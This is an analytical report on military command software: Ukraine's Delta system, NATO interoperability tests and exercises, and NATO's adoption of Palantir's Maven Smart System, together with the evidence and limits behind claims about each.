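Even a determined general can do this in only a few places. If Hlushchenko's infantry were in groups of three, his battalion had about 33 positions. At the same density, a 1,000-kilometre front would have nearly 2,400, and looking at each for one minute would take almost 40 hours. The general probably picks positions in the day's worst reports, so the units there receive most of the interference just when their commanders have the least time for it.

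### The same software under a new commander

Hlushchenko's story is also evidence against blaming software for the interference, which required nothing more advanced than radio. The visiting officers came in person and gave orders through a brigade commander standing next to them. They also demanded that his whole battalion switch to one radio channel so they could listen to individual positions. He resisted for about a week. Signallers had to keep moving the relay equipment while Russian forces hunted for it, and he said some of them died because of these needless changes.

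The screens probably did make the visitors more confident. Live video shows a wood and perhaps a trench, but it doesn't show that the men in the trench haven't slept for three days or that Russian mines cover the path behind them. Someone who watches the front on video every day may think he knows it as well as the battalion does. Hlushchenko doesn't name Delta, and the streams he mentions could have come from other programs.

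People other than senior officers may also be watching drone streams. hromadske's *From Syrskyi to Drapatyi* describes drone operators in Donetsk region who renamed their stream "Bring Back Fedorov" in July 2026. Their commander joked that "the Staff had to fend off calls". It isn't clear which headquarters he meant or what software carried the video, but the joke only makes sense if people outside the unit had seen the stream.

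The period after Syrskyi left is a better test of whether the software caused the interference. Ukrainian forces kept using Delta, crews entered far more into Mission Control than in the spring, and the system's architect joined the high command. If the software had been the cause, the interference should have continued or worsened, but by most accounts it declined. Brigade and corps commanders described Drapatyi's first three months with the word "freedom", according to ČT24, and he now gives orders through the normal chain of command. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up*, reports that Yurii Butusov, a front-line officer, said the top had run the army in "manual mode" and the new chief was starting to share power. Butusov also saw fewer reports, though he thought gaps remained.

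When Drapatyi took over as army chief, he promised, "I will not command every individual battle or operation" (*Ukraine's army chief Drapatyi on his vision for Ukraine's military*). One of his stated aims is mission command, in which a senior officer explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it.

Three months is a short test, officers have an obvious reason to praise a new chief, and he may become less patient after a serious defeat. But the change is hard to explain if Delta itself made generals interfere. More likely, Delta only makes interference easier, because a general can choose a coordinate without asking anyone what is there. Whether he sends it as an order depends on his habits and on what happens to officers who object.

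Delta already has tiered permissions, so the ministry could make such interference harder by hiding squad positions from the highest headquarters. The drawback is that a general who can see a single trench, and who asks the brigade commander about it instead of ordering ten men back in, might find out that it is empty.

Drapatyi's preference for statistics reduces the temptation to position squads from Kyiv, but it may put pressure on brigade commanders. Fedorov's plan for Mission Control included monthly rankings, and a commander who expects to be ranked may send his crews on flights that improve his numbers.

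## What did allied forces learn from working with Delta?

Ukraine was testing Delta with NATO's systems in 2019, when most of its army still preferred paper maps. Since then, allied engineers have connected their software to Delta, and allied troops have trained against Ukrainian crews who use it.

### What an interoperability test checks

NATO's members run different command software, and an interoperability test checks whether information from one system arrives in another in a usable form. The Russian howitzer on Delta's map, for example, is an entry in Delta's own database, which a Polish or German program can't read, so Delta first converts the entry into an agreed format. The other program converts it back and displays it, and the testers compare the two screens. The howitzer should appear in the same place, as an enemy, with the same type and time of sighting. If the time is lost,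 a howitzer that left six hours ago will appear to still be there.

The format in which Delta sends data limits what the receiving program can do with it. Lieutenant Colonel Yelyzaveta Boiko of the ministry's innovation centre told Rozouvan that Delta could send its full picture in two formats (*Ukraine's Delta battlespace management system may be used in NATO joint planning*). NATO Vector Graphics describes the symbols, lines and areas to draw. The Multilateral Interoperability Programme's format describes the objects themselves in a common data model, so the receiving program can also search them or calculate with them.

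Most of this testing happens at CWIX, an annual NATO event in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026) describes a setting where countries can "try-fail-fix and try again". A pass therefore means that engineers got a connection to work, possibly after several failed attempts. The test network also has kilometres of fibre-optic cable, while Delta's users at the front often have only a satellite link.

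NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which runs CWIX, defines success more strictly, requiring that another country be able to understand the information, trust it and act on it. Matching screens can establish only that the information is understood, because a brigade's false report that it still holds a trench would appear on both screens just as a true one would.

### Delta's results

According to CSIS, Delta proved compatible in 2023 with 15 command and situational awareness systems from 10 countries, including three that NATO had developed. Root Nation's *Ukrainian Delta system passes NATO tests and is ready to integrate F-16* reports 10 systems from 15 countries, which is less likely because subtracting NATO's three would leave seven systems for 15 countries. Delta also proved able that year to exchange data over Link 16, the NATO data link that F-16 fighters use.

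NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) reports that the Ukrainian team tested one standard in each of its first three years at CWIX, four the following year and five in 2024. The five standards covered 13 of the event's focus areas, and the data included medical and logistics information as well as positions. The team wanted to find technical faults before more Western weapons reached Ukraine.

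The link to TOPAZ, Poland's artillery fire control system, had the most obvious use at the front because Ukrainian gunners already had Polish Krab howitzers and Rak mortars that work with it. At CWIX in 2024, Delta sent TOPAZ battlefield information, including the positions of friendly troops. Sending a target's position directly to the gun's computer avoids retyping errors, and one wrong digit in the hundreds of metres moves the aim by at least 100 metres. CSIS does not report how many batteries use the link in combat.

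At REPMUS, a naval exercise in Portugal, Delta had to help direct machines as well as exchange data. In September 2024 the Ukrainian navy used it to coordinate more than 50 uncrewed platforms in the air, on land, on the water and below it. A year later the number was over 100, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian combat system DELTA became primary command platform for combined multinational team* (2025). In the 2025 exercise Delta was the command system for a multinational "red team", which played the enemy, and Vezha carried the video from all the team's drones. Sailors from other countries were therefore working under a Ukrainian system, which is closer cooperation than receiving its data.

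The 2026 exercise was larger still, with more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies, according to NATO figures in The Brussels Times' *NATO maritime exercise tests 300 drones in push for uncrewed supremacy* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry announced that Delta had connected every drone and radar that transmitted data under STANAG 4817, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed platforms in different environments. It did not say how many of the 300 systems used the standard, and connecting 30 would be a much smaller achievement than connecting 250.

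The ministry also reported no integration failures. Volný's *Ukrajina se do NATO dostala zadními vrátky* (2026), a Czech article, points out that the ministry has an interest in a good result and that its announcement doesn't cite the organisers' assessment. The same caution applies to the Ukrainian team's opinion, reported in Delo.ua's *Українська система Delta довела повну сумісність зі стандартами НАТО* (2026), that Delta worked without interruption over unstable connections and that Vezha was more convenient than foreign video platforms. The claim about unstable connections is more valuable, because CWIX uses cables, which remove that problem.

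### Half a day in Estonia

In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy and coordinated their side of the battle through Delta. In one scenario, a force of several thousand British and Estonian soldiers had to switch to a mechanised attack. Radio Svoboda reports that a single Ukrainian team of about ten people notionally destroyed 17 vehicles and struck 30 other targets in half a day. Over the whole day, the Ukrainian operators defeated two battalions without any losses. The result shocked the leaders of the NATO units involved, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Radio Svoboda.

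The NATO force made the Ukrainians' task easier. One participant recalled that it drove around without camouflage, put up tents and parked its armoured vehicles. The Ukrainian officer known as Crow told Méheut and Konovalova that vehicles appeared constantly on Delta.

How much of this was due to the software? A rough formula helps to separate the causes:

vehicles destroyed = vehicles in range × share found × share attacked in time × share of attacks that succeed

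In an invented but plausible example, 60 vehicles are in range, drones find 90% of them, the team attacks 80% of those in time, and 40% of the attacks succeed, so the team destroys about 17 vehicles. If the vehicles had been under nets and trees and the drones had found only 30% of them, the same team with the same software would have destroyed about six. If the camouflage had been as poor as in the first example but slower communication had halved the share attacked in time, the team would have destroyed about nine. The exercise produced only the final number, so it doesn't show the real percentages at each step.

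Delta's speed probably helped little against parked vehicles, which would still have been there after a long radio exchange. Speed mattered more against moving vehicles, and Delta perhaps helped most by keeping track of so many targets. If half a day means six hours, 47 strikes is about one every eight minutes. Ten people reading out, writing down and repeating each position by radio would have struggled to keep up, and two crews might easily have attacked the same vehicle. AI detection may have raised the share of targets found, as Crow believed, but a tank beside a tent in an open field is also easy for a person to spot.

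The operators' experience also contributed to the result. Their army had been fighting with drones for more than three years, and a British team given Delta the week before would probably not have done as well. Because nothing exploded, the share of successful attacks depended on the umpires' judgment. Neither Radio Svoboda nor Méheut and Konovalova explain how the umpires decided that a drone had hit, or whether the NATO side could jam the drones and hunt their crews, as Russian forces do every day. The operators' team lost nobody all day, so either it hid extremely well or the NATO side couldn't hit back.

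The exercise is therefore strong evidence that a conventional force will suffer badly if it doesn't hide from drones, but weaker evidence about Delta. Repeating the scenario with the vehicles concealed, and again with the Ukrainians limited to radios, would have separated the effect of poor concealment from the effect of Delta.

ČT24's *Ukrajinci „potopili“ v rámci cvičení fregatu NATO* (2026) describes the REPMUS exercise that September, summarising a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report whose Ukrainian source took part. The Ukrainian-led red team, which included Americans, Britons and Spaniards, won all five scenarios, in which the NATO side practised defending ports and convoys. It hit one frigate so many times that the ship would have sunk in a real battle. The source said the defenders "didn't even see our weapons."

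That remark concerns sea drones that are hard to detect, and it would be true even if the red team had planned its attacks on paper. ČT24 also reports that, under the rules, the side attacking the ships was declared the winner. If this means that the attackers could hardly lose, their five wins out of five are less impressive. NATO's spokeswoman confirmed that the exercise took place and called it a historic milestone for Ukraine's role.

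### "Ours does not"

On 12 May 2026 Daniel Driscoll, the civilian head of the US Army, told senators that Delta was "absolutely incredible". He said that it "fully integrates every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" into one network, and added, "Ours does not" (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of the Department of the Army*, 2026).

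Driscoll overstated what Delta does. In late 2024 it was still not fully integrated even with Kropyva, the gunners' program. But he was mainly talking about the U.S. Army. A month earlier, soldiers in Europe had shown him that their programs couldn't share information with one another. He blamed decades of budgeting that rewarded companies for guarding their intellectual property, which left the army with "walled gardens". He was also asking the senators for fewer restrictions and a more flexible budget, and it helped his case to say that a poorer country had better software.

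The army responded by imitating Delta's openness rather than buying the program. In early May it had started Operation Jailbreak, an event at Fort Carson in Colorado where engineers were trying to make thousands of pieces of equipment send and receive data. Driscoll estimated that 30 to 50 companies had joined within ten days, among them Palantir, the maker of Maven. He said the Ukrainians had taught the army that once equipment shares its data, generative AI can be added to help with decisions.

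The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, asked how long Ukraine had worked this way. "I would say the entire war," Driscoll answered. He promised results within six weeks. The army expected to need five years to give all its divisions their new command system, but Driscoll considered that too slow and wanted it done in two or three.

### From an enquiry to a letter of intent

In April 2025 Kateryna Chernohorenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for digitalisation, announced that a NATO country had asked about obtaining Delta. Ukrinform's *NATO member mulling export of Ukraine’s DELTA battlefield awareness system* quotes her as calling the country a "very kind partner" that had supplied various weapons, but she would not name it. The two sides still had to agree on how an export would work and who would license it, according to Defense Mirror's *NATO Country Seeks Ukraine’s Delta Combat System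 in Possible Export Deal*. Six months later, Kohanets said only that they were considering export models.

Germany is the first country to go further, though it may not be the one that enquired. Its army tested Delta in October 2026 in an exercise with other European partners and Ukrainian instructors. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius then said he wanted to develop the system with Ukraine and test it in the German armed forces, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *German Army tests Ukraine's DELTA combat system, considers its use in Bundeswehr*. On 23 November he and his Ukrainian counterpart, Yevhenii Khmara, signed a letter of intent in Berlin. The Kyiv Independent's *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system* reports that Germany may adapt Delta and build new features, and that it plans to help pay for the system's development.

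Germany has not yet bought Delta or gained access to it. LB.ua's *Німеччина першою отримає доступ до української системи DELTA* (2026) notes that Germany and Ukraine still have to sign a separate agreement on the practical, technical and legal conditions. Because Ukraine will keep its combat data, a German Delta would start with an empty map, and Germany would have to find and train its own people to fill it.

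Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German Army, had already ruled out simply adopting the Ukrainian system. In a podcast in early October, he said that Delta could help most with uncrewed systems, but that the army first had to find out in practice which functions suited its procedures and structures (Berliner Zeitung, *KI im Gefecht*, 2026). NCIA (2026) similarly argues that interoperability across NATO also takes common training and procedures.

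### Tested but not adopted

In July 2024, after five years of tests, NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote that Delta was "poised to become a cornerstone of allied interoperability". Six months later its spokeswoman, Lieutenant Commander Danielle Moser, told Rozouvan that Delta "has not been adopted/adapted by NATO". She added only that the alliance could potentially use it to plan joint operations.

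The two statements are compatible because CWIX exists to let countries exchange information while keeping their own software. The better Delta connects to other systems, the less reason NATO has to replace them with Delta. Adopting it would also have meant running the alliance's headquarters on a program that a non-member was rewriting every few weeks for its own war. Moser answered in January 2025, before the exercise in Estonia, so her answer can't show what allied commanders concluded from their defeat there.

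NATO bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters in spring 2025. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025) lists Ukraine among the participants in the June event but doesn't mention Delta. Its example of artificial intelligence at the event is NATO's Maven system.

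## What does NATO's Maven Smart System do, and who in its headquarters uses it?

NATO bought Maven before showing it at CWIX, whereas Delta went through five years of interoperability tests without NATO adopting it. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) cites an alliance official who said that, for technical reasons, Maven would not undergo formal testing at the event alongside the other systems. A SHAPE representative told Rozouvan that the software was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". NATO was therefore relying on Maven's record with other users, probably the American military above all.

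### From drone video to "the pit"

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The first software only had to pick out vehicles, people and buildings. Google worked on the project under a small contract but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industrial partner.

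Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes the Maven Smart System as a 2021 spin-off of Project Maven that gathers data from many sources into one searchable database. Project Maven's detection software still supplies some of that data. An American officer sees a detected vehicle inside a yellow box and can compare it with radar data, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces without changing programs.

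The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which must be ready to deploy at short notice, developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps deployed to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), an extract from the book *New Cold Wars*, describes "the pit", an intelligence centre on an American base more than 1,600 kilometres west of Ukraine. Officers there used technology developed from Project Maven to help Ukraine find Russian forces.

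Early in the war, a senior American official met a Ukrainian general on the Polish border and showed him Maven on a tablet connected to Starlink. The general was certain that his troops had retaken a city, but the American data suggested otherwise. He phoned one of his field commanders and learned that the Americans were right. This is one of the few public accounts of a senior commander being corrected with a battle management system, although the phone call settled the matter. Three years later, the corps headquarters responsible for Siversk was also wrong about its own troops.

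American law and policy limited what the pit could pass on. President Biden had ruled that US forces should not directly target Russians, so officers gave the Ukrainians general guidance but withheld precise targeting data. They also gave Ukraine a version of the technology that did not depend on the most sensitive American intelligence. However, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, summarising a July 2026 report in The Times, writes that the United States used Maven to pass on detailed coordinates of Russian equipment and positions.

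The two accounts may describe different years, or differ on what counts as targeting data. A drone crew can use a position that is an hour old, or accurate only to a few hundred metres, to decide where to search, but a gunner cannot aim with it. The book extract says that Ukrainian drones became a crucial source of precise targeting data, which fits this division of labour. The extract also describes the limits in much more detail than 24 Kanal's single sentence, so it is the better guide to the period up to early 2024.

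In Ukraine, generals got a single picture of Russian movements and communications, but field commanders said that it never reached soldiers in the trenches, though the Americans had hoped it would. Delta already gave its users a map on their phones and tablets. The Ukrainians also built a substitute for Maven from commercial satellite images, social media posts and location data from phones that Russian soldiers had left on.

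### One entry for each unit

NATO's Maven Smart System mostly serves headquarters that are not fighting a war. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists its purposes as targeting, planning, combining intelligence, following events and speeding up decisions. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, drawing on The Times, gives the example that Maven would quickly flag it if Russia moved soldiers from its 76th Air Assault Division towards the Estonian border.

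To raise such an alert, the software has to connect reports that look unrelated. Detection software can count armoured vehicles at a railway siding in a satellite image, but the image may not show which division owns them. An intelligence report may name the division without giving its destination, and a video of a passing train may show neither. NATO and Palantir solve this with a common data model, which they call an ontology. It has one entry for the division, linked to its equipment, its garrison and the reports about it.

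In *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, Gustave, the chief data officer at SHAPE, describes how this works there. Her slides show data coming from member nations, NATO's own headquarters, forces that nations make available to the alliance, and open sources. Much of it needs cleaning first. One nation records fuel in litres and another in gallons, and the same brigade may be "Unit A" in one database and "Bde 1" in the next. AI can convert the quantities, link the two names, remove duplicate tanks, and flag a truck recorded as driving at 500 miles an hour.

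The slides also describe using AI to fill gaps, such as predicting a vehicle's fuel use from its speed and the terrain. A planner needs to know which numbers a nation reported and which the software estimated, because the two look alike on a dashboard. Linking errors are just as hard to see, and software that links 10,000 records with 99% accuracy would still assign 100 of them to the wrong unit.

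SHAPE's needs are very different from those of a Ukrainian regiment. One of its applications tracks the readiness of NATO's own forces and shows nothing about the enemy. Gustave explains that it took too long to give her commander an accurate view of which forces could carry out NATO's plans, since their readiness keeps changing. AI now helps to find inconsistencies in the data from 32 nations, a dashboard displays the result, and officers can ask a language model about it. Inaccurate reports can still mislead commanders, as they did Ukraine's at Siversk. A country may report a battalion as ready when half its tanks are in the workshop, and cleaning the report's format won't reveal that.

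Language models also extract the people, places and things mentioned in intelligence reports and suggest how they are related. This produces a structured list of enemy units for wargames and simulations. Gustave's slides list Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama as already in use. The American version had relied on Anthropic's Claude, according to CSIS.

The slides list Safran AI, part of a French aerospace group, for finding objects in images. NATO does not appear to have published figures on how well its system detects objects. The only public figures for Maven are American and date from 2024. Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software, and only 30% in snow.

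The models have changed since, and CSIS writes that the American system's performance has improved dramatically. But the snow figure matters to an alliance with a long Arctic border, and nobody has published a newer one. Probasco found that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had learned to switch off an algorithm when they noticed it becoming less accurate. An officer at SHAPE who sees only the finished map, and not the images a soldier looks at all day, probably can't notice this.

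### "Not for targeting"

NATO's 32 members will not put their intelligence into one system unless they can control who sees it, so Maven checks each user's identity and clearance against labels attached to the data. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, gives the example of a commercial satellite image that a nation may share on condition that NATO does not use it for targeting. Normally, everyone who handles the image has to read and remember the condition. In Maven, a label in the image's metadata keeps it out of the targeting tools.

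Lubecke said that the software cryptographically binds the label to the image, so the label should stay attached when the image moves between systems. He contrasted this with databases protected only at the perimeter, where anyone who gets inside can see everything. Delta's tiered permissions address a similar danger.

A label protects only the item it is attached to. An analyst may see a missile launcher in the restricted image and write a report that gives its coordinates. Unless the report carries the same condition, those coordinates can still reach the targeting staff. A language model that summarises hundreds of documents creates the same problem on a larger scale. Lubecke's example doesn't cover either case.

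NATO also keeps the data on its own servers, which has not removed French and German reservations about depending on Palantir.

Staff can build their own applications using the common data. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs SHAPE's Task Force Maven, said in June 2026 that his team had connected 15 existing systems in less than a year and that users had built just under 50 applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Later that month he said users had built more than 50. He expected hundreds of people to be building software by the end of the year.

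This is quick compared with ordinary military software, and it lets an officer who understands a problem solve it directly. But officers usually leave a NATO post after a few years, and someone else then has to maintain what they built. The task force had only eight members in mid-2026. David told AFCEA that it would double in size over the following months and that he planned to retire in early 2027.

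### From contract to accreditation

NCIA and Palantir completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined what it needed. An analyst at the British defence institute RUSI called that speed "insane by defence standards" (RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025)). He added that military software normally takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is often out of date by then. NATO saved some of that time by negotiating only with Palantir, so it never compared Maven with competing bids. It didn't disclose the price.

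SHAPE first used the system in May 2025, during exercise Steadfast Deterrence. That August, more than 100 people attended training at the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, which designs and directs NATO's largest headquarters exercises. The centre's account of the training, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), describes one course for general users and another for developers. It also reports that the joint force command at Brunssum had its own Maven task force, under a navy captain, and was leading the system's introduction at the operational level. David said that the next exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025, would be the first real test.

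*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that SHAPE and Brunssum were running the software by March 2026, and that the joint force command at Norfolk expected it in April or May. On 13 May, the Joint Warfare Centre announced that all of Allied Command Operations' headquarters were using it. If Norfolk received the system on schedule, its staff had been able to use it for at most six weeks by then.

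In June NATO announced that its Maven Smart System had reached full technical operational capability and that its Security Accreditation Board had cleared the system for the alliance's classified network. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reproduces a SHAPE statement, dates the capability milestone to 22 June. NCIA confirmed in a letter to SHAPE that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. David said the board's clearance gave him authority to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

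Accreditation means that NATO's security authority accepts the risk of storing classified information in the system. It does not show whether the software labels tanks correctly or summarises reports faithfully.

### Full or initial?

The full technical capability announced in June seems to cover only the software and the network it runs on. That is narrower than full operational capability, which armed forces usually declare when every unit that is meant to have a system also has the trained people, procedures and support to use it. SHAPE's statement that the milestone "paves the way for further implementation" in subordinate headquarters supports this reading.

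News reports soon dropped the qualification. AFCEA wrote that the system had reached full operational capability, as did Rozouvan (2026) in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Readers could easily conclude that the headquarters had finished learning to use the system.

Then on 30 November, Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, an interview with David, reported that Maven had achieved *initial* operating capability "for the alliance" earlier in the year. Neither NATO nor Forces News has explained how the system could have full capability in June and only initial capability in November. The terms may refer to different groups of users. Forces News writes that everyone in Allied Command Operations can already use Maven and that NATO expects to extend it to the whole organisation, so the capability could be full for the first group and initial for the second.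 Alternatively, the software may have been complete while the people and procedures had reached only the initial stage, or the reporter may have picked the wrong term. In any of these cases, Maven was still being introduced at the end of 2026.

### Scripting the enemy

The largest public test of Maven came in May 2026 during Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a nine-day exercise set in the Arctic and the High North. *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, states that about 8,000 military and civilian staff took part and that the headquarters used Maven to follow events and make decisions. It gives no example of how the headquarters did so. Its details are about the people who ran the exercise, nearly 550 of whom used the system.

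Most of the war in a headquarters exercise is simulated. Writers prepare events, known as injects, such as a ship changing course or an undersea cable failing, and release them one by one for the headquarters to react to. A separate team then decides how the enemy responds. *AI in Audacious Training* (2026), from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, describes two tools in Maven that speed up this work. The first drafts a storyline and injects for planners to edit. The second proposes enemy moves in response to the allied side's latest actions.

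Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, cited these functions when NATO announced the June milestone. They are useful because thousands of officers have to wait when a team of writers is slow. But this work is different from showing a commander where Russian forces are, and less risky, because a mistake in a draft wastes an editor's time, while one on an operational map could send troops to the wrong place.

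An exercise of this kind also makes Maven's main task easier. The exercise writers know exactly where the imaginary enemy is and can enter its position in the right format. Snow doesn't hide tanks unless it is scripted, and brigades don't conceal the loss of a town. If one Maven tool proposes the enemy's move and another displays it, a smooth result may show mainly that the two tools work well together.

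The Joint Force Training Centre in Poland ran a smaller trial during another exercise in 2026, Loyal Leda. A small team gave an AI agent the exercise's reference documents and used it to help write events during the unscripted phase. The trial was meant to find the tool's limits as well as its uses, but Allied Command Transformation does not report which limits were found.

The day after Steadfast Deterrence ended, Allied Command Transformation wrote that its two training centres were still setting up a plan to compare the old way of working with the new one. They might measure how long it takes to write a list of events, how quickly the enemy team responds, and how much of the material they can reuse. Experts would also judge whether the enemy's moves were credible. These measures should show whether Maven helps the exercise staff, but not whether a joint force command that uses Maven makes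 better decisions than one that doesn't.

No independent evaluation of NATO's version appears to be public. American operations might provide harder evidence. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before, but that figure measures only pace. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. It adds that the first day's targets reportedly included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex. Al-Monitor doesn't establish whether Maven's data played any part in that strike. However, officers are less likely to catch a mistake such as an outdated entry for a building when they have to check a thousand targets in a day.

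### Twenty people and two thousand

24 Kanal applies the most quoted claim about Maven to NATO, writing that 20 operators can now handle analysis that used to require about 2,000 specialists.

The numbers come from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She writes that during the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the corps matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

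That wording allows an uneven comparison. The staff of 2,000 may include analysts, technicians and planners in many places, whereas the 20 are only the people inside the cell. The corps also had help from outside the cell. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and during an exercise Probasco's team watched company engineers sit beside the soldiers and teach them to use the system. If 180 outside helpers had contributed to the corps's result, the saving would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The study doesn't give the number of outside helpers for either side of the comparison.

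It also doesn't define "performance". The corps may have processed as many targets per day as the Iraq cell, spent as little time on each, or made as few mistakes. These are different achievements, since a small team can work faster if it accepts more mistakes. Probasco had good reasons to leave this out, because the system was in operational use and her subject was how the army developed it. She based the study on interviews with people in the corps, the Pentagon and the companies involved, and on one exercise she observed in June 2023. Most of the people she interviewed had helped build Maven and were proud of it.

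Scarlet Dragon is also an exercise. It runs from simulations to live fire, but its practice targets do not shoot back, move to a hospital car park or jam the satellite link. Twenty years separate the two cells, and satellite images were far scarcer in 2003. Better sensors and networks would have produced some of the saving even without AI.

CSIS names the corps and the exercises when it repeats the claim, which can mislead without those details. The corps's cell found targets, chose among them and passed them to firing units. SHAPE plans the defence of a continent, follows Russian movements and asks nations for troops, and few of its staff do the work that Probasco described. NATO has not reported that Maven allowed it to cut any posts. The study is good evidence that software can remove much of the manual copying from targeting, but it doesn't show how many people SHAPE needs.

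### Screens, foothills and PowerPoint

Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, told The Times that anyone entering SHAPE's operations centre would see Palantir on all the screens, according to 24 Kanal's summary. Startmag reports that he also said "if NATO had to fight, it would use Palantir", which is a forecast. His claim about the screens could well be true, since an operations centre follows events around the clock and a live map suits that work, but it describes only one room. Mosley also had a commercial interest in promoting Palantir. The Times reported that the company was bidding for a contract on NATO's air defence software, and NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* shows Palantir among the firms that signed such contracts on 7 July 2026.

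Vice Admiral James Morley, the deputy commander at Norfolk, sounded much less certain that March. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he told Rozouvan. He also urged care over how data enters and leaves the system. Morley was not selling Maven, but he spoke before his headquarters had received it and four months before Mosley's remarks appeared. The two statements are compatible, because a headquarters can install new software throughout the building in a week and still take years to learn how to use it.

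David's account to Forces News in November is the most informative because it distinguishes between ranks. He said admirals, generals and air marshals were enthusiastic, and the resistance came from "the frozen middle", officers of about his own rank who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". He called that attitude understandable but dangerous.

He is not a neutral judge of either group. His superiors had made the project a priority, so he had reason to praise their understanding, and a program's director is more likely to blame slow progress on habit than on the software. His colleagues may have better reasons than habit for keeping their slides. Maven was still new to them, and a slide can be sent to an official in a national capital who has no Maven account. An officer who has to answer for a briefing may also want to check every item by hand. Forces News did not interview any of these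 colleagues.

If David is right, though, the generals' enthusiasm matters less than it seems, because mid-ranking officers prepare what generals see. A major might copy Maven's map onto a slide at six in the morning for a general who sees it at nine. By then the positions are three hours old, and the general cannot click on a symbol to find its source or notice that a newer report has contradicted it, so he loses most of Maven's advantages over a paper map. Exercise staff have started to hold some of their briefings in Maven, which avoids this problem. It is not publicly known whether the joint force commanders do the same.

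Only one usage figure is public. David told AFCEA in mid-2026 that NATO's system had more than 10,000 users. That is more people than took part in Steadfast Deterrence, so accounts have clearly spread beyond a few enthusiasts. Like Delta's totals, the figure counts accounts rather than regular use, and David gave no breakdown by headquarters or rank. Forces News writes that all 32 member nations have access, but that doesn't show how many of them use it.

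The American figures are larger but no more precise. CSIS puts the number of US users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. It estimates about 80,000 a year later by assuming that the number doubled every six months, as Palantir claims.

There appears to be no public account of the North Atlantic Council viewing Maven or receiving a briefing drawn from it. Gustave's slides mention the Council only for approving NATO's first alliance-wide data strategy, in February 2025. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a senior civilian official, welcomed the June milestone on behalf of NATO's digital staff, but he spoke about sharing data securely and did not describe anyone using Maven. NATO bought the system for its military headquarters, so any Maven material that has reached the Council was most likely presented on slides.

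## What have Britain, France and other European allies chosen?

NATO bought Maven for its own headquarters, but each member state chooses the software for its national forces. Britain has made Palantir a partner, and France is building a rival to Maven. Germany is looking for suppliers other than Palantir, while the Netherlands uses Palantir's software but plans to replace it. Officers from all four countries also serve in NATO headquarters, so they may work with Maven there whatever their own governments decide.

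### Britain's partnership with Palantir

Defence Secretary John Healey signed the partnership with Palantir on 18 September 2025. According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir will invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, and the partnership will identify "opportunities" with British defence that could be worth up to £750 million over five years.

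The £750 million is the relevant figure for the armed forces. It represents opportunities worth at most £150 million a year, rather than orders. Keir Starmer's government left office in 2026, so its successor will decide how much of it becomes contracts. DSEI Gateway News' *UK announces GBP1.5bn partnership with Palantir* (2025) gives the other sum in its headline, which could give the impression that Britain had ordered £1.5 billion worth of software.

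Palantir and the British military are to develop tools for data analysis, intelligence, decision support and targeting. The announcement focuses on the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it and checking the result. The software would combine open and military sources and offer commanders faster options for an attack. The tools would be part of the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme meant to have many suppliers. The announcement does not mention Maven. It describes a future ministry in which "every soldier, analyst, and commander" can use its data.

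The government also described the technology as "already being proven on the battlefield in Ukraine", but gave no figures for detection rate or time saved. Delta's record in Ukraine is not evidence for Palantir's products, because Ukrainians built Delta themselves.

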